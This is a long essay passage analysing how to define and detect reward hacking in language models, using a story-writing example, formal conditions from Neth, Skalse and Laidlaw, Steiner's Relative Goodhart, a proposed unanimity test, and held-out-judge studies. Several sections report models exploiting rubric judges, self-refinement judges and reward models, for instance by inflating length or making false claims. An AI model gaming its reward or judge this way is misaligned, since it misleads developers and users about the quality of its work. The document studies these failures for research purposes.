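Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own condition, *Compactness*, concerns the states that reach a given level of true utility within the available resources, ignoring the features' lowest possible values. For every level, this set of states must be closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually reach a state that is undesirable or requires more than the available resources. Under this condition, optimising any proxy that omits a feature will eventually push true utility below any chosen level, as long as one of the omitted features can fall far enough.

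Neth finds Compactness both too weak and too strong. The condition holds in the example above, but the story writer that starts at (2, 2) still gains, because warmth cannot fall below 0. Compactness also rules out any true utility with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Compactness also requires the most of R. It still holds if the zero point and unit of true utility change, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But it can fail if the differences in utility between states change, even when their order stays the same. Neth shows this by using an S-shaped curve to squeeze *x* + *y* into the range between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its rank and the machine ends up in the same corner, but Compactness no longer holds. Anyone who bases a charge of hacking on Compactness therefore has to believe there is a fact about how much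 better one story is than another.

*Minimal Balance* requires much less, only that in any feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one left-out feature is above its minimum. Neth justifies this by imagining the features as parties bargaining over fixed resources, where a good deal would not leave every absent party with nothing. The condition holds in the example because the best state has a warmth of 3.32. The machine therefore never ends up in the best state.

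For this, R only has to identify a best state, not rank the others. That is enough to make the proxy hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because moving from the best state to the one with the highest proxy score raises the proxy and lowers true utility. But it is a poor basis for accusing a particular model, because Minimal Balance holds whether the story writer starts at (2, 2) or (3, 3), and every writer falls short of the best possible stories.

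*Actual Balance* holds if some left-out feature is above its minimum at the start, and the start is better than every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum. This is true at (3, 3), because no story without warmth scores above 4.25, but not at (2, 2). Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may gain by making each paper slightly less significant, but it ends up worse off than before if it floods the journals with versions of the same paper.

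If Actual Balance holds, full optimisation of the proxy leaves things worse than they were, as Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires. The condition depends only on the order of the states, and Neth adds that the order can be incomplete. The starting point must rank above the states without warmth, but other pairs can remain unranked.

| Condition | What R has to provide | What follows if the machine fully optimises the proxy |
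|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Sizes of differences, apart from the choice of zero and unit | True utility falls below any chosen level, if a left-out feature can fall far enough |
| Minimal Balance | A best state | The result is not the best possible |
| Actual Balance | An ordering, possibly incomplete, with the start above the end | The result is worse than the start |

An evaluator who follows Hume could therefore use Baker's ranking with gaps to bring a charge of hacking, provided the true judges all prefer the stories from before training. A ranking is also enough for what Neth calls "chill optimization", in which developers train on a proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy. They don't need to know how much worse things are, though Neth admits that even noticing a decline is difficult.

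The size of the loss does require a scale. Neth measures the loss from using a proxy against either the best possible state or the starting point. In the example, the loss is about 2.40 against the best state. It is 1.75 against a starting point of (3, 3) and −0.25 against (2, 2), where the negative loss is a small gain. A developer deciding whether a better proxy is worth its cost would want these numbers. Someone who only has a ranking can say that training made the stories worse, but not whether the damage was serious.

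All of this still assumes some R. Neth sets aside the problem of how to weigh features against each other, because he wants to show that proxies can fail even if there is a correct way to weigh them. But readers of stories disagree about the weights. A true utility of *x* + *y* represents the taste of someone who values surprise and warmth equally, and another reader might care twice as much about warmth.

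### Several readings of one person's taste

Steiner, in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five AI Alignment Forum posts about machines that learn human values, doubts that even a single person has an R. In the usual picture, which he calls Absolute Goodhart, a proxy drifts away from a person's True Values. He objects that people are physical systems, and nobody can work out what they want without first choosing how to model them. The modeller has to decide, for instance, what counts as part of the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he writes that even the exact state of his brain would allow different conclusions about what he wants, and several of these could be acceptable models of the same person.

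Steiner instead proposes Relative Goodhart, which compares ways of inferring values only with each other. The old arguments about proxies diverging from True Values become arguments about inferred values diverging from each other.

Suppose a reader votes on fifty pairs of stories, and in every pair the more surprising story is also the warmer one. "This reader likes surprise" and "this reader likes warmth" fit the votes equally well, but they lead to different predictions about a space epic that is full of surprises and has no warmth. If the developers adopt the first explanation and train on it for long enough, the model will move towards stories like this, where the two predictions differ most.

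Steiner thinks the danger lies in these areas of disagreement. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he argues that there is no hidden paradise in the strange states where models of our preferences diverge, because the notion of human preferences itself breaks down there. He gives the example of ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. If exactly one model were true, and all were equally likely, it would make sense to average the ratings. The average is about 102, so the person should order the meal. But if all ten are just acceptable descriptions of the person, there is no special reason to average. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic models and skip the meal.

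In easy cases, it makes little difference whether there are True Values. Under any sensible model of the people who built the boat-racing system, they wanted the boat to finish the race.

One of several objections from readers of the sequence was that Goodhart's law still applies if there are no true values, because it works as an impossibility result, and such results are stronger when they hold even under favourable assumptions. If optimising a proxy is dangerous even when there are true values to aim at, the reader argued, their absence can only make the problem worse, or at least different. Steiner replied that he was asking how to talk formally about misalignment without a unique standard to judge it by.

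The objection gives developers a good reason to distrust any proxy, but it is less useful to someone judging a finished model, who has to say that the model did badly by some standard. Discovering that there is no true reward R does not support the claim that the model did badly by R.

Another commenter suggested filling the gap with "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Someone replied that this is closer to poetry than to a utility function. People have values in the ordinary sense, but not a single function that makes every departure from it bad. Reflection also may not bring people's tastes closer together. More time in galleries might leave Olivia surer about Matisse and Felicity surer about Picasso.

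A third suggestion was that people have coherent preferences within each environment, even if these change between environments. Steiner did not accept this either, because people sometimes act irrationally even within a single environment, and then no utility function fits their behaviour neatly. A reader might want an epic after every comic story and a comic story after every epic, and it isn't obvious which choice should count as their taste.

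Relative Goodhart can show a developer where to be careful, but not that a model has failed. If the reader with the fifty votes really loves surprise, the cold space epics are a success.

### One reader's taste as the proxy for another's

The formal definitions don't distinguish a proxy that is a flawed copy of R from one that is another person's taste. The proxy in the first example of a story writer, which scored space epics highest, could be the sincere taste of a reader who loves them. If a company trained a model for this reader and the training worked perfectly, the model would write only space epics.

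Now let R be the taste of the second reader from the earlier table, who scores plain tales, comic twists and space epics at 3, 6 and 2. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition again counts the model as having hacked its reward. But nothing has gone wrong, because the model gave the epic lover what they wanted and the second reader has a different taste.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that this problem is widespread. Each reader's taste is a hackable proxy for the other's unless they agree about every pair of policies or one of them doesn't care which policy the model follows. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, with at least two actions available and every situation reachable. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy's probabilities can shift slightly in any direction and the result will still be in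 the set.

Agreeing about every pair of policies is harder than agreeing about every pair of stories, because a policy can mix kinds of story. The first reader gives a plain tale 2, a comic twist 6 and a space epic 4. Another reader might give them 2, 6 and 3, which ranks the stories in the same order. Suppose one policy writes only space epics, while another writes comic twists 40 per cent of the time and plain tales 60 per cent. The mixed policy averages 3.6 for both readers, so the first reader prefers the space epics, at 4, and the second prefers the mix, because they give space epics only 3.

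| Reader's scores (plain, comic, epic) | Space epics only | 40% comic, 60% plain |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 2, 6, 3 | 3 | 3.6 |

The readers disagree about which policy is better, so each one's taste is hackable with respect to the other's, even though they never disagree about which of two stories is better. With a single prompt, two readers rank all policies alike only if their scores differ at most in zero point and unit. In Neth's model, then, a ranking of stories is not enough to judge most changes in policy. The evaluator must also know how strongly readers prefer one story to another, or else rank whole bodies of work directly.

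Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. If the set of policies is finite, however, then for any reward function there is usually a different one that is unhackable with respect to it and does not give every policy the same score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition to this second theorem, because the theorem fails if all the policies lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation.

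Two points always lie on a line, so the exception doesn't help an evaluator who is comparing only one base policy with one trained policy. If two readers each prefer one of the policies, they either agree or disagree, and if they disagree, their tastes are hackable.

A real language model probably does not meet the conditions of the first theorem. It has far fewer parameters than there are possible stories, so the policies it can learn are unlikely to contain an open set. This makes little difference in practice, because two readers' tastes are hackable if the readers rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, and such a pair is usually easy to find.

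The epic lover example shows that requiring an actual decline, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, does not solve the problem, because nobody chose the epic lover's taste to stand in for the second reader's. Both definitions treat P and R as two functions and include no reason to judge P by R. One remedy is to consider what the designers wanted the proxy to stand for. Another is to require several standards to agree before calling a gain on the proxy a hack.

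### The unanimity test

Let A be a set of *admissible standards*, meaning ways of judging the outputs that the evaluator has agreed to count as reasonable. A policy π, trained from a base policy π₀ on a proxy P, has hacked its reward if

J(π, P) > J(π₀, P), and J(π, R) < J(π₀, R) for every R in A.

If the trained policy is at least as good as the base policy by even one admissible standard, the change counts as a difference of taste.

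This test draws on existing ideas. Economists have long used the Pareto criterion, which ranks one outcome below another when it is worse for someone and better for nobody. Baker's theory of taste similarly relies on agreement among true judges. The ranking shared by all the admissible standards is also an incomplete ordering of the kind Neth allows, although here it ranks whole policies.

Suppose the first and second readers supply the only two admissible standards, and training again produces a model that writes only space epics. If the base policy wrote mostly plain tales, as in the earlier table, the stories get better for the first reader and worse for the second, which is a difference of taste. But if the base policy wrote 80 per cent comic twists and 10 per cent of each other kind, training lowers the first reader's score from 5.4 to 4 and the second reader's from 5.3 to 2. The evaluator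 can tell that this is a hack without deciding which reader is right.

The test also helps when readers disagree about how to weigh features. In the example with surprise and warmth, suppose a reader values surprise *w* times as much as warmth, so true utility is *wx* + *y*. Training from (3, 3) changes true utility from 3*w* + 3 to about 4.25*w*, which is a decrease if *w* is less than about 2.4. Training from (2, 2) lowers true utility only if *w* is less than about 0.89.

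Suppose the critic and the developer agree that surprise matters at least half as much as warmth and at most twice as much. Then the model that started at (3, 3) has hacked its reward, and the one that started at (2, 2) has not. They only have to agree on the two limits. If the result is worse at both, it is also worse at every weight in between, because J is an average and its change at those weights is a mixture of the two declines.

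Steiner would have a developer avoid stories on which reasonable standards diverge, while an evaluator using the unanimity test has to clear a model that writes them. These positions are compatible, because being careful requires less evidence than making an accusation. But the test will miss some cases. A model could do much worse by nine admissible standards and very slightly better by the tenth, and the evaluator would still have to clear it.

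### Which standards are admissible

Adding a standard to the list A can reclassify a hack as a difference of taste, but never the reverse, so the developer has a reason to want a long list and the critic a short one. If the list contains only one standard, the test gives the same result as Laidlaw and colleagues' definition for any reasonable proxy whose value training has raised.

At the other extreme, the list could include the proxy itself. Training raised the proxy, so the trained policy is better than the base policy by that standard and can't count as a hack, whatever the model writes. The same is true if the list includes the epic lover, whose taste happens to match the proxy exactly. Anyone who accuses this model of hacking has to explain why the epic lover's taste doesn't count, and they can't derive that explanation from the mathematics.

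In some tasks, the reason for rejecting a standard is obvious. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. One problem asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, which is 4. A model trained on the sum of the two rewards answered 1. Nobody would accept brevity alone as grounds for calling this an improvement, because a short wrong answer is useless to someone who needs the remainder.

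Even when everyone agrees that both correctness and brevity count, the verdict can depend on their weights. In a simplified version of the problem, Li and colleagues compare a policy that always gets the reward for brevity with one that aims for correctness. Let ρ be the chance that the second policy succeeds on correctness when no single answer earns both rewards. If the true reward gives correctness a weight of w_P and brevity a smaller weight, w_A, the brief policy is worse exactly when ρ × w_P > w_A.

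With ρ at 0.9, the same model behaviour is a hack under weights of 0.9 and 0.1 but not under weights of 0.52 and 0.48, since 0.9 × 0.52 is 0.468, which is less than 0.48. If both pairs of weights were admissible, an evaluator who applied the unanimity requirement to this comparison would call it a difference of taste.

With stories, deciding which standards to admit revives the dispute about the nature of taste. A realist would admit only the one correct standard, if anyone could find it. A follower of Hume would admit the standards of the true judges, and could exclude the epic lover for having read nothing but space epics. A contextualist or a simple relativist has no general reason to exclude anyone with a settled taste. An expressivist would say that the list of admitted standards itself expresses attitudes towards different ways of reading. A critic and a developer who disagreed about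 whether the stories got worse may now disagree about whether to admit the epic lover's standard.

Still, this disagreement can be easier to settle. The critic and the developer can agree on a list before training, when neither knows exactly what the model will write, and they can discuss a standard apart from any particular product.

*Goodhart: Endgame* suggests that such choices need no deep justification. Steiner, its author, thinks people may want a machine to reason about them in a particular way, and he credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea that people can fill gaps in their preferences by picking something that seems good to them. This is more convincing for one person's taste than for a dispute between two people. The epic lover can choose how others should interpret their votes, but the critic has no reason to accept that interpretation as a standard for stories in general.

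A long list of standards doesn't guarantee a fair test, because they may all miss the same thing. Neth warns that even a set of proxies can miss a feature that nobody can measure, and Li and colleagues note that groups of reward models share systematic errors. If the list contained only reward models that gave no weight to warmth, all of them would approve of the move from (3, 3) to a story with no warmth.

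A reader who cares only about surprise would also approve of the move, and may be sincere. The move is a difference of taste if the list includes this reader, but a hack if the list includes only people who value surprise at most twice as much as warmth.

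## Testing with judges kept out of training

The unanimity test compares policies by a list of admissible standards, but readers can't write their standards down for an evaluator to apply. Both readers and models can still say which stories are better. Researchers often test for reward hacking by comparing the scores that training raised with scores from a *held-out judge*, a person or model whose verdicts played no part in training.

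### The procedure

An evaluator who runs this test goes through four steps:

1. Fix the training judge, meaning the reward model or model judge whose score training will raise.
2. Choose one or more held-out judges.
3. Save copies of the model throughout training, have each copy respond to the same prompts, and score the responses with both the training judge and the held-out judges.
4. Compare the scores. If the training judge's score pulls further and further ahead of the held-out score, call the widening gap reward hacking.

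Baldo and colleagues, who trained the galactic story writer, applied the last step more strictly and required the held-out score to fall before they counted a case as reward hacking. On the looser reading, a gap between the training and held-out scores is enough, even if both are rising at different speeds.

The test goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how far developers can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Paying people to judge enough responses would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model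 scored its responses.

Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the original ones. With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The gain rises to a peak and then shrinks. According to the formula, it has vanished by the time *d* is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues also tried having the language model write many responses and keeping the one that the small reward model scored highest. The curve was then d(α − βd), which returns to zero at twice the value of *d* at the peak.

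Gao and colleagues defined the gold score as the truth in this experiment and built the small models only to imitate it, so the gold score is right whenever they disagree. An evaluator who picks a held-out judge for stories can't make that judge right by definition, and the training judge usually wasn't built to imitate it.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the test to models that answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, and the training judge decided whether a response met each criterion. The reward was the weighted share of criteria the response met.

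They trained the same small model four times, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in both medicine and science. The held-out judge was a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the base model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 per cent of the medical criteria and 75.8 per cent of the scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on roughly 92 per cent of both. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judges, so any gap had to come from how the judges applied them.

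A gap in total scores doesn't show which rewards the model gained through a judge's mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked at the criteria that the training judge had only just begun to credit, and asked what share of them the panel rejected. They call this the *exploitation rate*:

exploitation rate at checkpoint *t* = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums run over every criterion for every prompt, and *w* is the criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint *t* but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise.

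Suppose a judge of stories has newly credited a surprising twist (weight 5), a consistent plot (weight 3) and a vivid setting (weight 2). The three panel members all reject the twist, split over the plot and all accept the setting. The exploitation rate is the weight of the twist divided by the total weight, 5/10, or 50 per cent. The split over the plot counts in the model's favour, much as a single dissenting standard does in the unanimity test, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

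| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training score rose steeply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. The two scores stayed close together under the strong judge.

The rate can rise even if the model isn't getting better at exploiting the judge. If the model makes the real improvements first, a growing share of the remaining credits will be mistaken ones. But the medical model trained with the weak judge did get worse. Its score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

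The problem persisted even with a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel members to compare the medical model trained with that judge against its base model. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 per cent without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the base model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

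One possible reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9 per cent to being correct or leaving something out. During training, the responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues say this evidence is only correlational.

The same three models thus gave opposite verdicts on the same policy, depending on their instructions. An evaluator who changes the judge model but keeps the rubric will not find out whether the rubric is at fault.

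Judges without a rubric have weaknesses too. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine model judges on 150 examples where length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Without a rubric, the judges picked the right response only 36 to 54 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. With one, they were right 64 to 84 per cent of the time. But in the medical comparison, the judges without a rubric rejected the trained model's responses even though these were longer, so a preference for longer responses can't explain their verdict.

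### What carries over from medicine to stories

Most of the medical criteria concern whether a response contains something, which anyone can check by reading it. Stories have criteria like this too, such as whether the plot explains how a sister who drowned can be pouring tea.

The judges' typical mistakes would probably carry over as well. In 36.0 per cent of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required several things and the response had only some of them. In 34.6 per cent, the judge credited something the response never stated, and in 29.4 per cent it accepted something merely similar or related. A judge of stories could make the first mistake by giving credit for "a twist that earlier scenes prepare" to a story that has a twist but doesn't prepare it. The lopsided rubrics would probably carry over too, because it is easier to list what a good story contains than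 all the ways a story can be tedious.

In questions of taste, it is harder to infer from the panel's rejection that the training judge made a mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference, "not ground truth", but in medicine and science they had reasons to trust it. They found that its members agreed with human experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other. Whether a dose is wrong also doesn't depend on who judges it. If three models all deny that a story has charm, we know only that they share this opinion.

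The lost points for conciseness fall somewhere in between. A patient with an urgent question has a practical reason to want a short answer, but Hume would call a preference for long or short stories innocent.

### College essays and human raters

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024) used a task closer to taste, with people as the held-out judges. The task was to improve 23 students' personal essays for college applications. For five rounds, one copy of a language model scored each essay and suggested changes, and a second copy rewrote it. The model's parameters never changed, so any reward hacking had to arise within the conversation.

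Three people rated each essay from 1 to 10, using the same rubric as the model. They gave an overall score and separate scores for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. All the raters were native English speakers with a humanities background, and none saw two versions from the same series of revisions. Another copy of the model also rated the essays one at a time, without seeing the conversation.

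With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the conversation scored the revised essays much higher than people did. In the last round, people's scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The copy given each essay alone used the same model and rubric, and its scores stayed close to people's. A general bias toward machine prose therefore can't explain why the first judge's scores diverged.

Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier drafts the writer and the judge could see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores drifted from the people's, and drifted further with three drafts than with one. When the two saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A judge can therefore lose its independence by sharing the writer's context, even without being retrained. The gap was smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, but both models are several generations old, so these results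 are weak evidence of how large the effects would be in current ones.

For GPT-3.5, the human raters and the judge in the conversation kept agreeing only about grammar and punctuation, which both saw improve steadily. The raters saw depth, details and style stop improving after the first round, or decline in the last few. We would expect this if there is a fact of the matter about grammar but not about style, but also if there is one about both and GPT-3.5 was bad at recognising good style. Pan and colleagues treat the human scores as the true reward, which makes the growing disagreement reward hacking by definition, but they don't argue that the raters had better taste than the model.

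### Reinforcement learning for fiction

In tests on creative writing, the evidence of reward hacking sometimes doesn't depend on taste. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model using a reward model that had learned from 200,000 human choices between pieces of writing. Its reward rose higher than with any other method they tried, and its responses grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words). But the share of prompts on which it followed every checkable instruction, such as a word limit, fell from 83.36 to 80.41 per cent. Liao and colleagues call this classic reward hacking.

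The writing itself, however, improved according to Claude 4 Opus, a judge kept out of training. In its comparisons with reference texts selected by human experts, the model's share of wins rose from 3.93 to 7.95 per cent. The case that the model was hacking therefore rested on instructions that anyone could check.

Their remedy doesn't depend on taste either. It lowers the reward of every text that breaks an instruction until that reward is below the average of the text's group. Suppose three texts have rewards totalling 19, and the only one that breaks an instruction has a reward of 8. Subtracting 4 from that reward leaves it at 4 and lowers the group's average to 5, so training makes texts like it less likely. With this method, the model followed every instruction on 86.65 per cent of prompts, and its share of wins rose to 11.56 per cent.

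In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li and colleagues had people judge a story-writing model after training. The training score came from a reward model that had learned partly from screenwriters' choices. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 72.4 per cent of the time and preferred the starting model's 17.5 per cent of the time; the rest were ties. This is good evidence that training had not made the stories worse by those annotators' standards. Because the comparison came after training, it can't show whether a version from earlier in training would have done better.

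In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the screenwriters on about 60 per cent of story pairs and Claude 4 Sonnet on about 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. An evaluator who used either model as the held-out judge instead of the screenwriters would have measured a rather different taste.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, looked for a standard in expert prose instead. They first showed that ordinary model judges favour machine writing. Two leading models compared sections of academic papers with model-written versions and preferred the model-written ones between 63.5 and 84.6 per cent of the time. With a standard rubric written by a model, the model's version won every time.

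The researchers therefore had a model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics, keeping those whose rubrics best separated expert prose from model prose. For fiction, the expert prose came from out-of-copyright books, some by Pulitzer and Nobel prize winners. Each model tested had to continue a story from the middle of a scene. On a scale where the author's own continuation scores 10, training raised one model's score from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best of the other leading models scored 6.8. The scores came from GPT-5.6, which was not the training judge but used the same kind of rubric. In a small blind comparison, the researchers themselves preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's by 19 to 1.

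A count of surface features suggests a more mixed result.

| | Human authors | Before training | After training | After training with a reward for surface style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Overall surface similarity to the authors | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
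| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training brought the model's writing much closer to the authors' as scored by the rubric, but made it slightly less similar in surface features. Rewarding surface similarity as well corrected most of that loss and left the rubric score unchanged. If the developers wanted a convincing imitation of these authors, the very long sentences were a failure that the rubric didn't detect. They would need some other reason to object to long sentences if they only wanted good prose.

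### Swapping the roles

A gap may also appear if the developers train on the panel instead and the evaluator holds out the weak judge. The same symmetry made each reader's taste a hackable proxy for the other's.

For example, suppose a weak judge scores the three kinds of story from earlier, giving plain tales 2, comic twists 5 and space epics 8, while a panel gives them 2, 6 and 4. The base policy writes plain tales 20 per cent of the time and each of the other two kinds 40 per cent.

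| Policy | Weak judge's score | Panel's score |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Trained on the weak judge (space epics only) | 8 | 4 |
| Trained on the panel (comic twists only) | 5 | 6 |

A model trained on either judge scores lower than the base policy according to the other judge. The two judges' scores have a positive correlation of about 0.29 under the base policy, so each is a reasonable proxy for the other. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, each trained policy would therefore be a hack if the other judge supplied R.

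Even two equally good judges can produce a gap between their scores. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of a story's quality, on which they agree, and a quirk of the judge's own. Quality and quirks are independent, follow normal distributions and vary by the same amount. If developers select stories that the first judge scores 2 points above average, then on average 1 point will come from quality and 1 from that judge's quirk, so the second judge will score these stories only 1 point above average. The same happens if the judges swap roles. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of gap widens without the true score ever falling. That is a good reason to look for a decline, as Baldo and colleagues did, and not just for a gap.

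A model can also learn a stronger judge's quirks. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained models with three different judges and got results of comparable quality. But one judge, a frontier commercial model, rewarded longer responses, so more responses reached the length limit.

The swap would not always produce an equally large gap. In science, the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study credited a criterion that the panel's majority denied in 19.8 per cent of cases, and denied one that the majority credited in only 4.4 per cent. A model that satisfied the panel would therefore satisfy the weak judge most of the time. This shows only that the panel is stricter, which does not make it right. If another judge applied all the panel's criteria and also required a semicolon in every sentence, models trained on that judge would do well by the panel, but models trained on the panel would do badly by that judge.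 This would not be evidence that good stories need a semicolon in every sentence.

The evaluator should choose the held-out judges before training begins, because a critic who can choose a judge after seeing the model's work will probably be able to find one who dislikes it. In the academic writing experiments in *Aligning Autoresearch*, training on a first set of rubrics raised the model's score on that set from 8.1 to 11.0 but lowered its score on a second set from 10.4 to 7.0. Li, Jin and colleagues had designed the second set to target the faults that remained after training on the first, so a low score was to be expected and is not clear evidence of hacking.

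If the gap between the training judge's scores and the held-out judge's scores widens, training has fitted the model more closely to the training judge. An evaluator needs a further reason to side with the held-out judge before calling this reward hacking.

### Reasons to side with the held-out judge

One possible reason to test with a judge kept out of training is its independence from the reward. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) compared two model judges with a person who had labelled 48 citations. One judge came from the model family used for the reward, and the other came from outside it. The outside judge agreed with the person at least as well as the inside judge, which was more lenient where the two differed. In this case, the improvement from optimisation held up under the outside judge.

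But independence is symmetric, so it can't show whether the panel or the weak judge has better taste. It matters because training selects for responses that the training judge overrates, not for those that the held-out judge overrates. The held-out score is therefore a less inflated measure of whatever the two judges have in common. That is probably the truth when the question is whether a response mentions a drug's side effects, but it may just be similar tastes when the question is whether a story has charm.

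Expertise is a more direct reason to trust a judge. An editor knows more about grammar than most readers, and a developer would have no good reason to reject the editor's corrections. Hume's concept of true judges applies this idea to beauty. The rubric scores in *Aligning Autoresearch* are somewhat consistent with it, at least for academic papers. High-quality human papers outscored a leading model by 1.39 points, medium-quality papers by 0.95 and low-quality papers by 0.37. But someone first had to sort the papers by quality, so the result shows that two measures of quality agree, not that either is correct.

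The judges' expertise also has to suit the model's purpose. Suppose a company uses Reddit readers' votes to train a model to write stories, then asks screenwriters to judge the results. If the screenwriters dislike the stories, the model may have exploited the reward model, or screenwriters and Reddit readers may like different stories. If the company wanted to please Reddit readers, the screenwriters' disapproval would not show that anything had gone wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model reflects the particular annotators who helped train it.

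Users' endorsement avoids this difficulty if they are the people the model is supposed to please. It is most convincing when the held-out verdicts come from the same group whose choices trained the reward model. For example, someone could post the story writer's stories on Reddit next to the base model's and collect new votes. If the reward model's score had risen but readers voted for the base model's stories, the reward model would have failed to predict their choices, which was its purpose. Since the developer relied on the old votes, they couldn't dismiss the new ones as just another opinion.

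This would repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment with real readers in place of the gold model. It doesn't assume that Reddit readers have good taste. A finding of reward hacking would therefore show only that the model had exploited a prediction of their votes, and a critic who thinks little of their taste would not be satisfied if none were found. The benchmark that exposed the galactic stories uses a model judge with its own criteria, so its results are weaker evidence of reward hacking than new votes would be.

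Since a single story can't reveal a habit, the evaluator would also need to show each reader a whole batch from each model.

### Consequences for training

Developers who accept this test for hacking can stop training early when the gap grows. Keeping the best version of the galactic story writer would have left its benchmark score about four points higher. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a model for moving away from its original policy had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

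How far it makes sense to go depends on how much the training judge has learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the limit on the KL divergence from the original policy, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

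√min(log M, K).

Once *K* is well above log *M*, raising the limit adds no gain and increases the risk of hacking. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, but raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. These results assume that every comparison reflects the same gold reward. If the comparisons came from readers with different tastes, a larger *M* would not mean the same thing.

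Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write them with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judges, the training score was still at or near its highest at the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. But the new measure can't be used to detect a bad rubric. With the strong judge in medicine, it kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the base model.

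Stopping training at the version with the best held-out score also selects for the held-out judge's quirks, though far more weakly than training on that judge's scores would. To get a score free of this bias, the evaluator needs another judge who played no part in choosing the version.

Developers can also rotate judges or rubrics to give the model less opportunity to fit any one of them. When Li, Jin and colleagues then trained their academic writer on both sets of rubrics, its score on the second set recovered to 10.4 and its score on the first reached 11.3. On a third set, which they never used for training, it scored 9.6, compared with 8.4 for the original model. The third set provides the most useful evidence here because a judge that joins the rotation is no longer held out. They ranked models by the lowest of their three scores, so a model couldn't offset a low score on one set with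 a high score on another.

Neither method helps much if the judges share a bias. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were almost identical. Adding more models to a panel does not necessarily bring its ratings closer to people's either. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), purpose-built reward models matched human ratings of feedback on stories more closely than a panel of model judges did.

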